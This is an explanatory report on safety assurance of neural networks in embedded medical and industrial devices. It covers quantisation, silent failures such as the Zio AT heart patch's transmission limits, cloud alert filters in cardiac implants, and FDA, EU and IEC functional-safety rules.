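# Safety assurance of neural networks in medical and industrial embedded devices

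## What embedded neural networks do and how they fail silently

An embedded neural network is a small trained model that runs inside a piece of equipment, close to the sensor. Such networks detect irregular heartbeats in the signal from a chest patch, early bearing wear in a pump's vibration, or a leak in a gas detector's readings. Most run on a microcontroller, a cheap, low-power chip that runs the device's software and often has only a few hundred kilobytes of built-in memory. Because the device does its own computing, it can react within a fraction of a second and needs no internet connection.

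In a silent failure, the device keeps running and reports no fault, but its output is wrong or never reaches anyone. These failures are hard to notice because hardly anyone looks at the individual results, and a monitor may be quiet because nothing has happened or because it no longer works. The maker often learns of the failure from a complaint or an accident.

### From sensor to alarm

The sensor turns a physical quantity into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage at fixed intervals. The Zio AT, a heart-monitoring patch from the US company iRhythm, takes 200 measurements a second at a resolution of 10 bits, according to iRhythm's *Clinical Reference Manual*. It keeps only frequencies between 0.67 and 40 hertz, which removes most of the hum of mains electricity and the slow wander that breathing adds to the signal.

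The software then gathers the measurements into a window, a stretch of signal long enough to contain the pattern of interest. The number of values in a window is the sampling rate times the window's length times the number of channels. Darvishi (2026), in *Embedded Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Edge Devices*, gives the example of a three-axis motion sensor that takes 62.5 readings a second. A two-second window holds 375 values, or 750 bytes at 16 bits each. At the same precision, ten seconds of heart signal at the Zio AT's rate would fill 4,000 bytes. A phone can easily hold that, but a microcontroller may have only a few tens of kilobytes of working memory. That memory must also hold the network's intermediate results, the rest of the program and a second window, which fills while the network processes the first. Many designs therefore reduce the window to fewer values before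 the network processes it. In Darvishi's example, which concerns gesture recognition and not a safety device in use, the software replaces the 375 raw values with 33 summary numbers, such as the overall strength of the movement and its main frequencies.

Power is just as limited. A coin cell that stores 220 milliamp-hours and has to last a year can supply about 25 microamps on average. A chip that draws 5 milliamps while awake could be awake only 0.5% of the time, even if nothing else in the device used any current.

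Quantisation eases both limits. It means storing a network's numbers as small integers, usually 8-bit, so that the network fits and runs on a small chip. A network with 100,000 weights (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up 400 kilobytes in the usual 32-bit format and 100 kilobytes in 8 bits. The standard conversion is

r = S(q − Z)

where r is the real number, q is the integer that stands for it, S is the size of one step and Z is the integer that stands for zero. To choose S and Z, engineers run sample data through the network and note the range of values that occurs at each point. Suppose the values at one point run from −2.0 to 3.1. An 8-bit integer runs from −128 to 127, which is 255 steps, so S = 5.1 / 255 = 0.02, and Z works out at −28. To store the value 1.234, the software divides by 0.02, adds −28 to get 33.7 and rounds to 34. Reading it back gives 0.02 × (34 + 28) = 1.24,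 an error of 0.006.

Inside the chosen range, the rounding error never exceeds half a step, here 0.01, which a network usually tolerates. Outside the range, the error has no limit. A value of 4.5 becomes 127, the largest integer available, and is converted back to 3.1. If a patient or a failing pump later produces a stronger signal than any in the sample data, the chip flattens the peaks that matter without reporting an error. Darvishi therefore calls for representative calibration data and a new validation after quantisation.

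The network produces a score for each possible answer. In Darvishi's example, one gesture scores 0.9143 and three others share the remainder. The scores add up to one, but they are not reliable probabilities, and the designer has to choose a threshold above which the device acts, or require the same result in several consecutive windows. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity, the share of real events that the device detects, but lowers specificity, the share of event-free cases in which the device correctly does nothing. Once a score crosses the threshold, the device lights a lamp, opens a relay or sends a radio message that someone must receive and act on.

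### On the device, on a gateway or in the cloud

A maker can place the network on the device, on a gateway, or on its own servers. A gateway is a nearby box with a larger battery or a mains supply that collects data from one or more sensors and passes it on. On the servers, memory and power hardly matter, but data arrives only if every earlier link in the chain works.

Insertable cardiac monitors illustrate the last choice. These implants, some the size of a paperclip, sit under the skin of the chest and monitor the heart for abnormal rhythms for years. The implant's conventional firmware applies detection rules and transmits the episodes it flags. Many of these are false alarms, which take up a good deal of clinic staff time. To reduce that work, Medtronic and Abbott, two large manufacturers, have added neural networks that run in the cloud.

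Medtronic's AccuRhythm AI examines episodes that the implant has flagged as atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers) or as a pause between beats, and hides from the clinic those it classifies as false. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* (Katapadi, Chelikam and colleagues, 2025) reports that in validation it removed 88.2% of the false alerts and kept 99.2% of the true ones on 1,856 atrial fibrillation episodes from 955 patients. On 2,766 pause episodes from 382 patients, it removed 97.4% of the false alerts and kept all the true ones. In records of 19,320 patients at 140 US clinics, implants with AccuRhythm AI produced 58.5% fewer alerts that needed no action than implants without it. This comparison did not adjust for differences between the implants or between the patients, and the reduction was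 50.1% against Medtronic's own older implants. Medtronic employs two of the paper's authors. More importantly, the clinic comparison counted alerts that technicians had dismissed and did not search for genuine arrhythmias that the filter had hidden, so it is evidence about workload and not about safety.

Abbott's equivalents are CARE-AF, for atrial fibrillation, and CARE-Pause. The clearance summary that Abbott filed with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which Innolitics (2025) reproduces, describes two kinds of test for CARE-AF. The first used episodes that implants had flagged in 911 patients at 360 clinics, with at most two episodes per patient. The network removed 81.0% of the false episodes and kept 97.3% of the true ones, so it hid about 27 of every thousand true episodes that the implants had caught. In a test on 1,498 patients, CARE-Pause kept 99.2% of true episodes and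 removed 90.6% of false ones. The second CARE-AF test compared the whole system with a Holter monitor, an external recorder that patients wore for up to seven days. Of 151 patients enrolled, 135 had usable data. The system detected 99.4% of atrial fibrillation episodes, and 93.6% of the episodes it reported were real.

The Holter comparison is more informative than the other test, which starts from episodes the implant flagged and so cannot show which ones it missed. But the comparison is small. Abbott's *Post-Market Study Evaluating Assert-IQ™ ICM Performance Confirms Gold Standard Level AF Detection* (2026) reports that 39 patients had atrial fibrillation and that the system detected it in all of them. These patients had 1,004 true episodes in total, so a few patients with many similar episodes may account for much of the 99.4% sensitivity by episode. Sensitivity measured by time was 93.0%.

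A model that runs in the cloud is far easier to change. When Medtronic extended AccuRhythm AI to its older Reveal LINQ implant, the FDA (2023) cleared the addition without new testing of the implant, because the implant had not changed. The update required no contact with patients, and according to Medtech Insight's *Medtronic Adds AI In Reveal Linq Device To Reduce False Alerts*, the algorithms went live in the same week in all Reveal LINQ devices in the US, Australia and New Zealand. The network also uses none of the implant's battery power, as Abbott's technical lead points out in Abbott's *Changing the Game* (2026). He adds that Abbott locked its models when it submitted them to the FDA, so the models are easy to replace but do not change by themselves.

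A filter in the cloud can only remove alerts, so improving its neural network cannot recover an event that the firmware never flagged. If the firmware detects a share F of real events and the filter keeps a share K of those, the system catches F × K. For example, firmware that caught 95% of events and a filter that kept 97.3% of those would together catch 92.4%. A technician can see and dismiss a false alert, but a true alert that the filter deletes never appears on the clinic's screen. Katapadi and colleagues warn that too many layers of filtering may reduce sensitivity. They mention an alternative, the SmartECG algorithm from the German maker Biotronik, which labels doubtful episodes and leaves them in view.

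A battery-powered vibration sensor on a pump bearing can run a neural network on its own chip and send one short message when the score crosses a threshold. It can decide without a connection, and it saves the energy of transmitting the raw signal. But it usually discards that signal, so when it sends no alert, technicians have nothing to review. Updating the model means sending a new one over a weak radio link or having an engineer install it on site. A gas detector that shuts a valve by itself has even less use for the cloud, because the valve must close even when the connection is down. Closing the valve is a safety function, meaning a function that brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a hazard appears. Safety engineers call a failure that disables a safety function and is not revealed by any diagnostic a dangerous undetected failure.

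### Where silent failures come from

The oldest source of silent failure is the sensor. Many flammable gas detectors burn a trace of the gas on a heated catalytic bead and measure the extra heat. Silicone vapour, from a sealant or lubricant for instance, can coat the bead and stop the reaction. The detector then reads zero, as it does in clean air, so even a network that interprets every reading correctly would report no gas.

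In other cases the sensor works properly, but the device is used on people or machines unlike those in its training data. Darvishi notes that a model trained on laboratory recordings can fail when the sensor's mounting, the background motion or the enclosure changes. Testing can miss this problem if developers cut one long recording into windows and split them randomly between training and test sets, because the test windows then closely resemble the training windows and the measured accuracy is too high.

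Converting a network to run on the chip can also cause failures, for example by clipping values. Timing can cause them too. Darvishi's motion sensor takes a reading every 16 milliseconds, and if the calculation on one window takes longer than the interval before the next, the device may drop samples and feed the network a signal with gaps. The filter code on the chip may also differ slightly from the code that prepared the training data. A model can therefore pass every test on a developer's computer and perform worse in the product. During use, a memory fault can alter a stored weight and every result that depends on it.

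The last source of silent failure is the path from the alarm to the person who should respond. The network detects the event correctly, but the radio is out of range, the server holds the message back, or nobody is on duty to read it.

Some of these failures are present at release. Others come from drift, a change after release in the sensor, the inputs or the relationship between the input and the correct answer. Here, x is the reading and y is the true state of the pump or the patient.

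- **Sensor drift** changes how the physical world turns into x. The glue under a vibration sensor loosens, and the same bearing now gives a weaker signal.
- **Input drift** changes how often each x occurs, while the meaning of a given x stays the same. The plant starts to run the pump at a speed that was rare in the training data.
- **A changed link** alters the probability of y for a given x. The plant fits a new type of bearing whose healthy vibration resembles that of the old type when worn. In cardiology, the heart drug digoxin can depress a part of the ECG (the electrical trace of the heartbeat) in a way that otherwise suggests poor blood supply, so the same trace means something different in a patient who takes it.

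A maker can often detect sensor drift and input drift from the statistics of the readings, without knowing the correct answers. A change in the link between readings and correct answers may not affect those statistics, and then the maker can detect it only by comparing the network's outputs with the truth, such as the condition of a bearing once opened or a doctor's diagnosis.

### The Zio AT heart monitor

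The best-documented silent failure in this field involved the Zio AT heart-monitoring patch and was not a case of drift. The patch records continuously for up to 14 days and uses fixed rules to decide when to transmit. Under the current manual, for example, it transmits when ventricular tachycardia (a fast and dangerous rhythm of the lower chambers) reaches at least 120 beats a minute for 30 seconds, or when the heart pauses for four seconds. The wearer can also trigger a transmission by pressing a button. The patch sends a strip of ECG by Bluetooth to a gateway, which forwards it over the mobile network to iRhythm's server software, ZEUS. The trade magazine TechNation describes ZEUS as a deep-learning algorithm. A technician reviews the strip and posts a report for the doctor.

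iRhythm had put a ceiling on these transmissions: 100 that the patient triggers and 500 that the patch triggers automatically. Once a patch reached either number, it stopped sending events of that kind. It went on recording, and the doctor could read everything in the final report after the patient had returned the patch. In the FDA's *Warning Letter* (2023) to iRhythm, the agency observed that patches should have reached the limit only in rare cases and were reaching it more often than expected. The current manual gives some idea of how that can happen. It allows up to four strips an hour for each type of arrhythmia, and at that rate a single persistent arrhythmia would use up 500 transmissions in 125 hours, a little over five days.

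FDA inspectors visited iRhythm's plant in Cypress, California, in July and August 2022. The FDA (2022) listed 28 complaints since June 2019 about episodes serious enough that the doctor should have been notified, but that iRhythm had not reported during wear because of the limit. One patient had 32 minutes of ventricular tachycardia and lost consciousness, and the report came a week later. Two complaints from 25 October 2021 concerned deaths. In one, the doctor had asked to be notified immediately of the rhythms that preceded the death, but was notified eight days later.

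Prompt reports might not have saved either patient. One of them had ventricular fibrillation, which kills within minutes. iRhythm's manual warns that its reporting is too slow for such rhythms, and the median time from event to report was 53 minutes in the year to September 2024. The FDA complained partly that iRhythm had nevertheless marketed the patch for "high-risk patients" and "near real-time monitoring", when the agency had cleared it only for patients who did not need such monitoring.

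The patient had no way to notice when the device reached its transmission limit. The booklet for wearers explained that the patch and gateway do not flash or make noise when they work normally, and they did not do so at the limit either. Doctors got a small alert on a report, with no explanation of what it meant or what to do.

The alert path failed here, and no neural network was at fault. The patch's rules caught the events, but the deep-learning software on the server never received them. The case is still relevant to embedded neural networks because the same kind of path carries the output of any network on a patch, a pump or a wall-mounted device. A maker that tracked only the accuracy of its server model would have seen good figures, because they were calculated only on the events that arrived. A more sensitive detector on the patch could have made matters worse, since every extra trigger,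 true or false, uses up part of the allowance.

Some of the evidence was in tickets that iRhythm's own systems created automatically when a gateway had been out of contact for 4 or 24 hours. The company did not assess these tickets as complaints. Inspectors also found that when a patient's registration was incomplete, ZEUS collected the ECG but nobody could read it. iRhythm had known of this since 2017. In some cases the missing information was for billing or insurance. The company argued that the transmission limit was a design limitation, not a defect. The FDA replied that a limitation becomes a defect when patches reach it more often than expected. The agency also faulted iRhythm for reporting the two deaths about a year after it learned of them, although the legal deadline was 30 days, and for changing the detection algorithm in 2019 without a new clearance.

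In September 2022 iRhythm started a recall that consisted of new instructions and left the patches in use. RegDataLab's *Z-0183-2023 Class II Ongoing* (2022), a copy of the FDA's recall record, gives 28 September as the start date and lists both the transmission limits and the registration delays as reasons. The warning letter dates the recall over registration to 1 September. The copied record shows no end date for the recall, which is Class II, the middle of the FDA's three grades of seriousness.

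The warning letter followed on 25 May 2023. According to MedTech Dive, iRhythm's managers at first thought an internal note to file would cover the changes to the device. The company later submitted two applications. The FDA (2024) cleared the modified patch and gateway on 21 October 2024, and a second clearance on 30 October lists ZEUS as separate software that works with them (FDA, 2024). Both clearances relied on bench tests, without clinical testing, and neither public summary mentions the transmission limit.

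The current manual still includes the limits of 100 and 500, now as a warning to doctors. When a patch reaches either limit, an orange light flashes three times, stops for five seconds and starts again. Before that point, iRhythm's staff are supposed to contact the doctor and the patient and send another patch.

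## Rules for neural networks in medical devices

Regulators do most of their checking before a device goes on sale, when the maker can still compare the network's output with known correct answers. In one hypothetical example, people wear a chest patch for 14 days. A network on the patch's microcontroller looks for atrial fibrillation and long pauses between heartbeats. When it finds either, the patch sends a strip of ECG to a server, and a technician reads it. The patch also stores the full recording, which the maker can read after the wearer mails the patch back.

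### Device class and the 510(k) route in the United States

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Makers can sell most class I devices, such as bandages, without asking the agency first. Makers of class III devices, such as pacemakers, must prove safety and effectiveness, usually with clinical trials. Arrhythmia detectors belong to class II, so the maker of the patch would normally file a 510(k) application, named after a section of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

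In a 510(k), the maker shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the US market. Both must have the same intended use. Their technology may differ if the difference raises no new kinds of question about safety and effectiveness and test data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The maker of a patch with a neural network can therefore name a patch with fixed rules as the predicate.

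The application for the patch would contain the results of electrical and radio tests, software documentation, and a report on how well the patch detects arrhythmias. The amount of clinical evidence varies. The modified Zio AT needed none, whereas Abbott tested CARE-AF on patients.

Comparing a device with its predicate does not reveal a fault that both share. If the older patch stops transmitting after 500 events, a new patch with the same limit is equivalent in that respect. The clearance covers only the version the maker submitted. A significant later change needs a new 510(k), unless the FDA has approved it in advance under a predetermined change control plan.

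### The FDA's draft guidance on AI

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on what makers of AI-enabled devices should put in their applications and how they should manage the model over the device's life. It was still a draft on 2 October 2026, when *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that the agency had made finalizing it one of its top priorities for the next 12 months. Even final FDA guidance does not bind makers, but reviewers use it to decide what to ask.

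Much of the draft concerns data. The maker of the patch would explain where its ECG recordings came from, who labelled them, and how the labellers settled disagreements. The recordings should resemble those of future wearers in age, sex, race, severity of disease and recording equipment. The maker should also explain how it kept the test data independent of the training data. For ECG, this means at least that no patient appears in both sets, so the maker cannot assign windows to the sets at random.

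The maker then tests the finished model and reports the results with confidence intervals, both overall and for subgroups of patients. These intervals are wide when there are few patients. Abbott's perfect score on 39 patients, for example, is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 91% at the usual 95% confidence level. For a perfect score on a subgroup of ten patients, the lower limit would be 69%. The FDA also asks for evidence that repeated measurements agree and that users understand what the device shows them. It wants makers to treat missing or unclear information, such as the Zio AT's unexplained notice to doctors, as a risk in its own right.

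The draft is more tentative about what happens after release. The FDA acknowledges that a model's performance can decline when its inputs change, but the section on monitoring addresses makers who choose to monitor their devices as a way of controlling risk. Their plan should describe how they will collect and analyse data, look for the causes of a decline, deploy corrections and inform users. The patch in the example suits such a plan because technicians can search the full recording of a returned patch for events that the network missed, although the results arrive up to two weeks late. The maker of a smartwatch that discards its raw signal cannot do this.

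### Risk management under ISO 14971

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, and both the FDA and the EU recognise it. It defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. The maker lists the hazards, estimates the risk of each, compares it with limits the maker has set, reduces it where necessary and records all this in a risk management file. Design changes take priority over protective measures such as alarms, and warnings in the manual come last.

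For the patch, one entry in the file would be a missed pause. Suppose that 2% of wearers have a dangerous pause during the 14 days, that the network misses 3% of such pauses, and that one miss in ten leads to serious injury because the doctor does not treat the patient in time. The probability of serious injury is then

0.02 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.00006

or 6 in every 100,000 wearers. The maker could lower it by running a simple timing rule next to the network, which would catch long gaps between beats even if the network did not.

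To do the calculation, the maker must connect the network's miss rate with an injury. But ISO 14971 does not set an acceptable level of risk, and the 3% miss rate holds only for patients and signals like those in the test. If a new batch of adhesive weakens the signal and the miss rate rises to 15%, the risk is five times as high, while the file still shows the old figure. The standard requires the maker to collect information after release and to review the file when that information changes the risk assessment, but a silent failure produces little such information.

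ISO has written a companion to ISO 14971 for machine learning, ISO/TS 24971-2. Voting on its final draft, ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), closed on 21 May 2026. The companion adds no requirements to ISO 14971 and excludes large language models and generative AI. It covers risks from poor data, bias, training, testing and security, and gives examples of hazards. Makers should set the model's acceptance criteria, such as a minimum sensitivity, at the start of development so that test results don't influence the criteria. ISO also distinguishes these criteria from the limits for acceptable risk. A network can meet its sensitivity target and still be too dangerous, for instance if nearly all the events it misses are long pauses.

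The companion also notes that a model may need retraining after a period of use, either at planned intervals or continuously as new patient data come in. The maker still has to decide how far sensitivity may fall before the model must be retrained, and how to detect the drop.

### Software development under IEC 62304

IEC 62304, which dates from 2006 and was last amended in 2015, describes how to develop and maintain medical software. The manufacturer assigns the software to class A if it could not contribute to an injury, class B if it could contribute to a minor injury at worst, and class C if it could contribute to death or serious injury. The manufacturer has to assume that the software will fail, because engineers cannot calculate the probability of a programming mistake as they can the failure rate of a resistor. The manufacturer can choose a lower class if something outside the software,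 such as a separate hardware circuit, reduces the risk.

A missed pause can be fatal, so without such a safeguard the software on the patch would be in class C, which requires the most evidence. The maker writes requirements and a detailed design, tests each unit of code and then the whole system, and keeps a record of every version and every known problem. The standard also covers code the maker did not write under these rules, such as a chip vendor's library for running neural networks. The maker must identify the library and its version, state what the patch needs it to do, and check the vendor's list of known faults.

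These rules suit the code around the network, including the filters, memory management and radio, and they ensure that the maker can always tell which weights are on which patch. They are less useful for the network itself. A reviewer can find a mistake by reading a rule such as "report a pause if no beat occurs for four seconds", but not by reading 100,000 weights. IEC 62304 also treats a failure as a departure from the specification, so if the specification calls for 97% sensitivity and the network misses 3% of pauses, none of those misses counts as a software fault. The standard leaves validation of the finished device to other rules, so a maker can comply fully and still have a network that works badly on patients.

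### ECG test standards

Two standards cover the testing of arrhythmia detectors. IEC 60601-2-47 applies to ambulatory ECG systems, which record while the patient goes about daily life. It sets limits on hardware properties such as electrical noise and frequency response, and requires the maker to disclose how well the detection software works. The American standard ANSI/AAMI EC57 defines how to test the software and report the results. Both rely on collections of ECG recordings in which experts have labelled every beat. The best known is the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, with 48 half-hour recordings selected from tapes made in the late 1970s.

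The software processes each recording, and a program compares its output with the experts' labels. A detected beat counts as correct if it lies within 150 milliseconds of a labelled one. With TP for events correctly detected, FN for missed events and FP for false detections, the maker reports

sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)

positive predictivity = TP / (TP + FP)

Positive predictivity is the share of reported events that are real. For atrial fibrillation, the maker calculates sensitivity and positive predictivity by episode and by duration. The maker also summarizes the results in two ways, by pooling all events and by averaging over recordings. If one recording has 98 episodes, all detected, and two others have one episode each, both missed, the pooled sensitivity is 98% and the average over recordings is 33%.

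The two standards let a reviewer compare detectors from different makers on the same signals, whether the software uses fixed rules or a neural network. Neither sets a minimum sensitivity for arrhythmia detection. The databases are public, so a developer can train a network on the same recordings later used to test it, which is why the FDA's questions about independent data matter so much here. The recordings come from conventional electrodes and tape recorders and have 360 measurements a second. A patch with its own electrode positions and 200 measurements a second produces a different signal. Replaying a stored file also bypasses the electrodes and adhesive, so it doesn't test how the detector performs when a patch has come loose. The maker needs recordings from the patch itself to test this.

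### Device classes in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since 26 May 2021, sorts devices into classes I (low risk), IIa, IIb and III. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. It is in IIb instead if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and in III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors vital signs is in class IIb if changes in them could put the patient in immediate danger. The patch would therefore be in class IIa if doctors use it to investigate occasional palpitations, and at least class IIb if they rely on it to warn them of dangerous pauses.

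Either way, a notified body has to assess the patch. Notified bodies are private or public organisations that EU countries authorise to check products. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) puts the number for medical devices at 51. The maker supplies technical documentation, proof of a quality management system and a clinical evaluation, which must use clinical data to show that the device does what the maker promises. A device that monitors a patient's clinical parameters also needs alarms for situations that could lead to death or a severe decline in health. After release, the maker must collect data on the device's performance under a post-market surveillance plan.

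The MDR has no provisions specifically about learned models, and it does not mention training data, logs of the network's output or drift. However, it requires the maker to develop software according to the state of the art, so a notified body can ask how the maker chose its training data.

### The AI Act's high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act, a general law on AI, addresses some of these subjects. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a product or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment. The patch meets both conditions. Simple class I devices, which their makers certify without a notified body, are not high-risk, according to *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high risk systems* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. A July 2026 amendment clarifies that software used only for convenience or to improve performance is not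 a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. A network that only estimates the patch's remaining battery life might therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, if the patch has another safeguard against running out of power.

The duties differ in how much they depend on a connection between the device and its maker.

| Duty | What the maker must do | What the patch needs |
|---|---|---|
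| Data (Article 10) | Use relevant and representative data, and check them for bias | No connection |
| Logging (Article 12) | Build in automatic recording of events over the system's lifetime | Memory on the patch |
| Keeping logs (Article 19) | Store the logs under its control for at least six months | A radio link, or the return of the patch |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Enable a person to notice faults, overrule the output and stop the system | Someone who receives the output and can judge it |
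| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | State the accuracy in the instructions and make the system resilient to faults | No connection to state the accuracy |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's lifetime | Regular data from devices or clinics |

Logging needs little memory. A network that gives one score for each ten-second window produces 120,960 scores in 14 days, which take up 121 kilobytes at one byte each. The choice of what to log matters more, and the AI Act doesn't list the events that a medical device has to record. A maker that logged only the alerts would have no record of the events that the network missed. A log that included the scores from quiet windows could show, for example, that the network had given every window almost the same score since the third day, which would suggest a loose electrode.

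Human oversight is harder to arrange. The wearer cannot tell whether a quiet patch is working correctly, and the technician sees only the strips it sends. In the example, effective oversight starts when the patch is returned and someone reads the full recording. For a device that is never returned and has no radio, the duty to monitor performance amounts to collecting complaints and reports from clinics.

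These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by a year to 2 August 2028 for AI in products, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also lets a maker that has sold at least one unit of a device model before that date keep selling the model without meeting the duties, as long as its design does not change significantly. This gives makers a reason to launch before August 2028 and then leave the network unchanged, even if its accuracy declines.

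### The dispute over double regulation

An annex to the AI Act lists the EU's product laws in two groups. For products in Section A, which includes medical devices, the high-risk duties apply directly, alongside the product's own law. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the duties apply only after the EU has written them into the product's own law. On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices from Section A to Section B as part of a reform of the medical device rules.

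Almost none of the AI Act would then apply directly to the patch. The Commission would have to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts further acts under the MDR, according to *Healthcare and Life Sciences* from the law firm Gleiss Lutz. *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, notes that no high-risk requirement would apply to a device until such an act made it applicable. Sebastian Fischer of the German testing company TÜV SÜD gave a more generous reading, reported by RAPS, in which the requirements would in effect move into the MDR's own annex of safety requirements. That reading depends on the Commission adopting those acts.

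Supporters of the move argue that makers otherwise have to satisfy two laws on the same subjects. The overlap is considerable for medical devices, since both laws require risk management, technical documentation, a quality management system and monitoring after sale. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a trade association of technology companies, defended a broader version, which would move all the products in Section A, and argued that critics had spread factual errors about it. The Commission says that small and medium-sized companies make up about 90% of the European medical technology industry, and argues that heavy requirements lead some of them to withdraw products or delay their launch. The European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025) gives the expected saving as €3.3 billion a year, but that is for the whole reform, not only the change to the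 AI Act.

The case against the move is that it would remove duties before anything replaced them. *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), by Health Action International, a non-profit that campaigns on access to medicines, argues that devices would keep the "high-risk" label without meaningful high-risk obligations, and that patients would depend on later acts with no guaranteed date or scope. This objection is fairly strong for silent failures. Patients would lose little on risk management and documentation, which the MDR already covers. But the MDR has no explicit counterpart to the duties on training data and automatic logs, which are the ones most likely to help a maker discover that a network has stopped working.

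The Digital Omnibus has also weakened the argument about duplication. On 7 May 2026, the Parliament and the Council agreed to keep medical devices in Section A and move only machinery to Section B. Under the regulation, the maker of the patch goes through one assessment, in which the notified body checks the AI requirements as part of the MDR procedure. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must also adopt acts that limit AI Act duties wherever the product's own law protects people equally well. Makers should need only one certificate, though they will still have to compare two legal texts.

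The reform proposal of December 2025 is still going through the legislative process, so the question is open again. The Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. That day, the TÜV-Verband, which represents German inspection companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Some of its members work as notified bodies and earn money from these checks. The full Parliament is due to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026), and must then agree on a final text with the Council.

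The reform would also abolish the fixed five-year cycle for renewing certificates (Trevino, *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*). Outside bodies would then lose one scheduled occasion to review how a network has performed in use. If the move to Section B took effect before 2 August 2028, the AI Act's high-risk duties would never have applied directly to any medical device.

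## Rules for neural networks in industrial safety functions

The rules for an industrial device depend mainly on whether people rely on it for protection, so two devices with the same microcontroller and similar networks can fall under different rules. A vibration sensor that warns a maintenance team about a worn pump bearing is advisory. If its network fails, the bearing breaks without warning and the plant loses some production. A camera that stops a press when someone reaches into it performs a safety function, and if its network fails, the press can crush a hand.

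The maker of the vibration sensor has to follow general rules on radio and electrical equipment, but no safety standard sets a minimum accuracy for the network. The maker of the camera has to comply with EU machinery law, usually by applying functional safety standards. Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on protective systems working correctly.

The AI Act, as amended in 2026 by the European Parliament and Council, makes much the same distinction. The first test is what the maker intends the component to do, but the Act also covers a component whose failure would endanger someone.

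A system that only gives advice can also become part of a plant's protection. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) lists decision-support tools among the systems that IEC 61508, the basic standard for functional safety, can cover if wrong results may affect safety. If the pump moves chlorine and the plant inspects it less often because it has the sensor, workers depend on the sensor to prevent a leak, even though it only sends messages. The buyer decides to reduce inspections, often without telling the maker, so the manual should state whether the sensor is suitable for this use.

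In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026) describe neural networks that help railway engineers maintain track circuits and points. They write that lives depend on detecting obstacles on the rails, so the industry does not currently use AI for that task. All of them work for Alstom, a train maker that would gain from wider use of AI.

### IEC 61508 and its failure limits

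IEC 61508 divides failures into two kinds. In a random hardware failure, a part such as a resistor breaks at an unpredictable time, although engineers can estimate how often this happens across many devices. A systematic failure has a fixed cause, such as a programming mistake or a wrong instruction in the manual. It happens in every copy of the device whenever the same conditions occur, until someone changes the design, the production process or the documentation.

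The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. The greater the risk a function must reduce, the higher the SIL it needs. Each level has two limits on dangerous failures, because some safety functions run continuously and others may not be needed for years.

| Level | Continuous or frequent use: dangerous failures per hour | Use at most once a year: probability of failure per demand |
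|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

Workers may reach into a press several times an hour, so the hourly limit applies to the camera. A gas detector may go years without a leak, so its limit is on the probability that it fails when one occurs. At SIL 2, it must respond to more than 99 leaks in 100. Plants keep the probability of failure low with periodic proof tests, which reveal failures the device's own checks miss, for example by holding test gas to the sensor.

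Engineers calculate these figures from the failure rates of the parts. For systematic failures, IEC 61508 instead prescribes methods, such as design reviews and particular kinds of software test, and makes them stricter as the SIL rises.

### Why learned behaviour fits poorly

The software rules in IEC 61508 assume written requirements, each of which engineers trace to a part of the design, to code and to a test. "Stop the press if the light beam is interrupted" is a complete requirement, but "Stop the press if a person is in the picture" leaves open whether a gloved hand, or a worker half hidden behind a crate, counts as a person. A neural network learns what counts as a person from its training images.

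The technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) lists this missing specification among the obstacles to verification, together with limited test coverage, unpredictable behaviour and drift. Engineers normally measure test coverage as the share of a program's instructions that their tests have run. This measure does not work for neural networks, because a network runs practically the same multiplications and additions for every image. One test image therefore covers nearly all the code but gives almost no evidence of how the network will handle the next one.

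A neural network's failure to detect a person does not fit well as either a random hardware failure or a systematic failure. No part has broken, so the miss does not appear in the calculated failure rate. It is systematic in that every camera with the same weights would miss the same person in the same light, but there is no faulty line of code to correct. Retraining may fix that miss and cause another.

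Lefebvre Renard and colleagues point out that models typically reach 80 to 99% accuracy, far short of the SIL limits. The comparison is loose because accuracy is measured per image, while the limits are set per hour. A person stays in view for many images, so a network can miss them in one image and still detect them in another. But successive images look alike, so a network that misses a person in one will often miss them in the next few.

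IEC 61508 contains little about AI. One of its software tables rates the use of AI to correct faults. *AI at work* (2021) quotes the rating at SIL 1 as "neither recommended nor not recommended". At higher levels the table advises against this use. The entry concerns software that repairs other software, so it doesn't determine whether a network may be used to detect people. According to ISO/IEC's report, some other safety standards forbid AI outright.

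### ISO 13849 and standards for sensors

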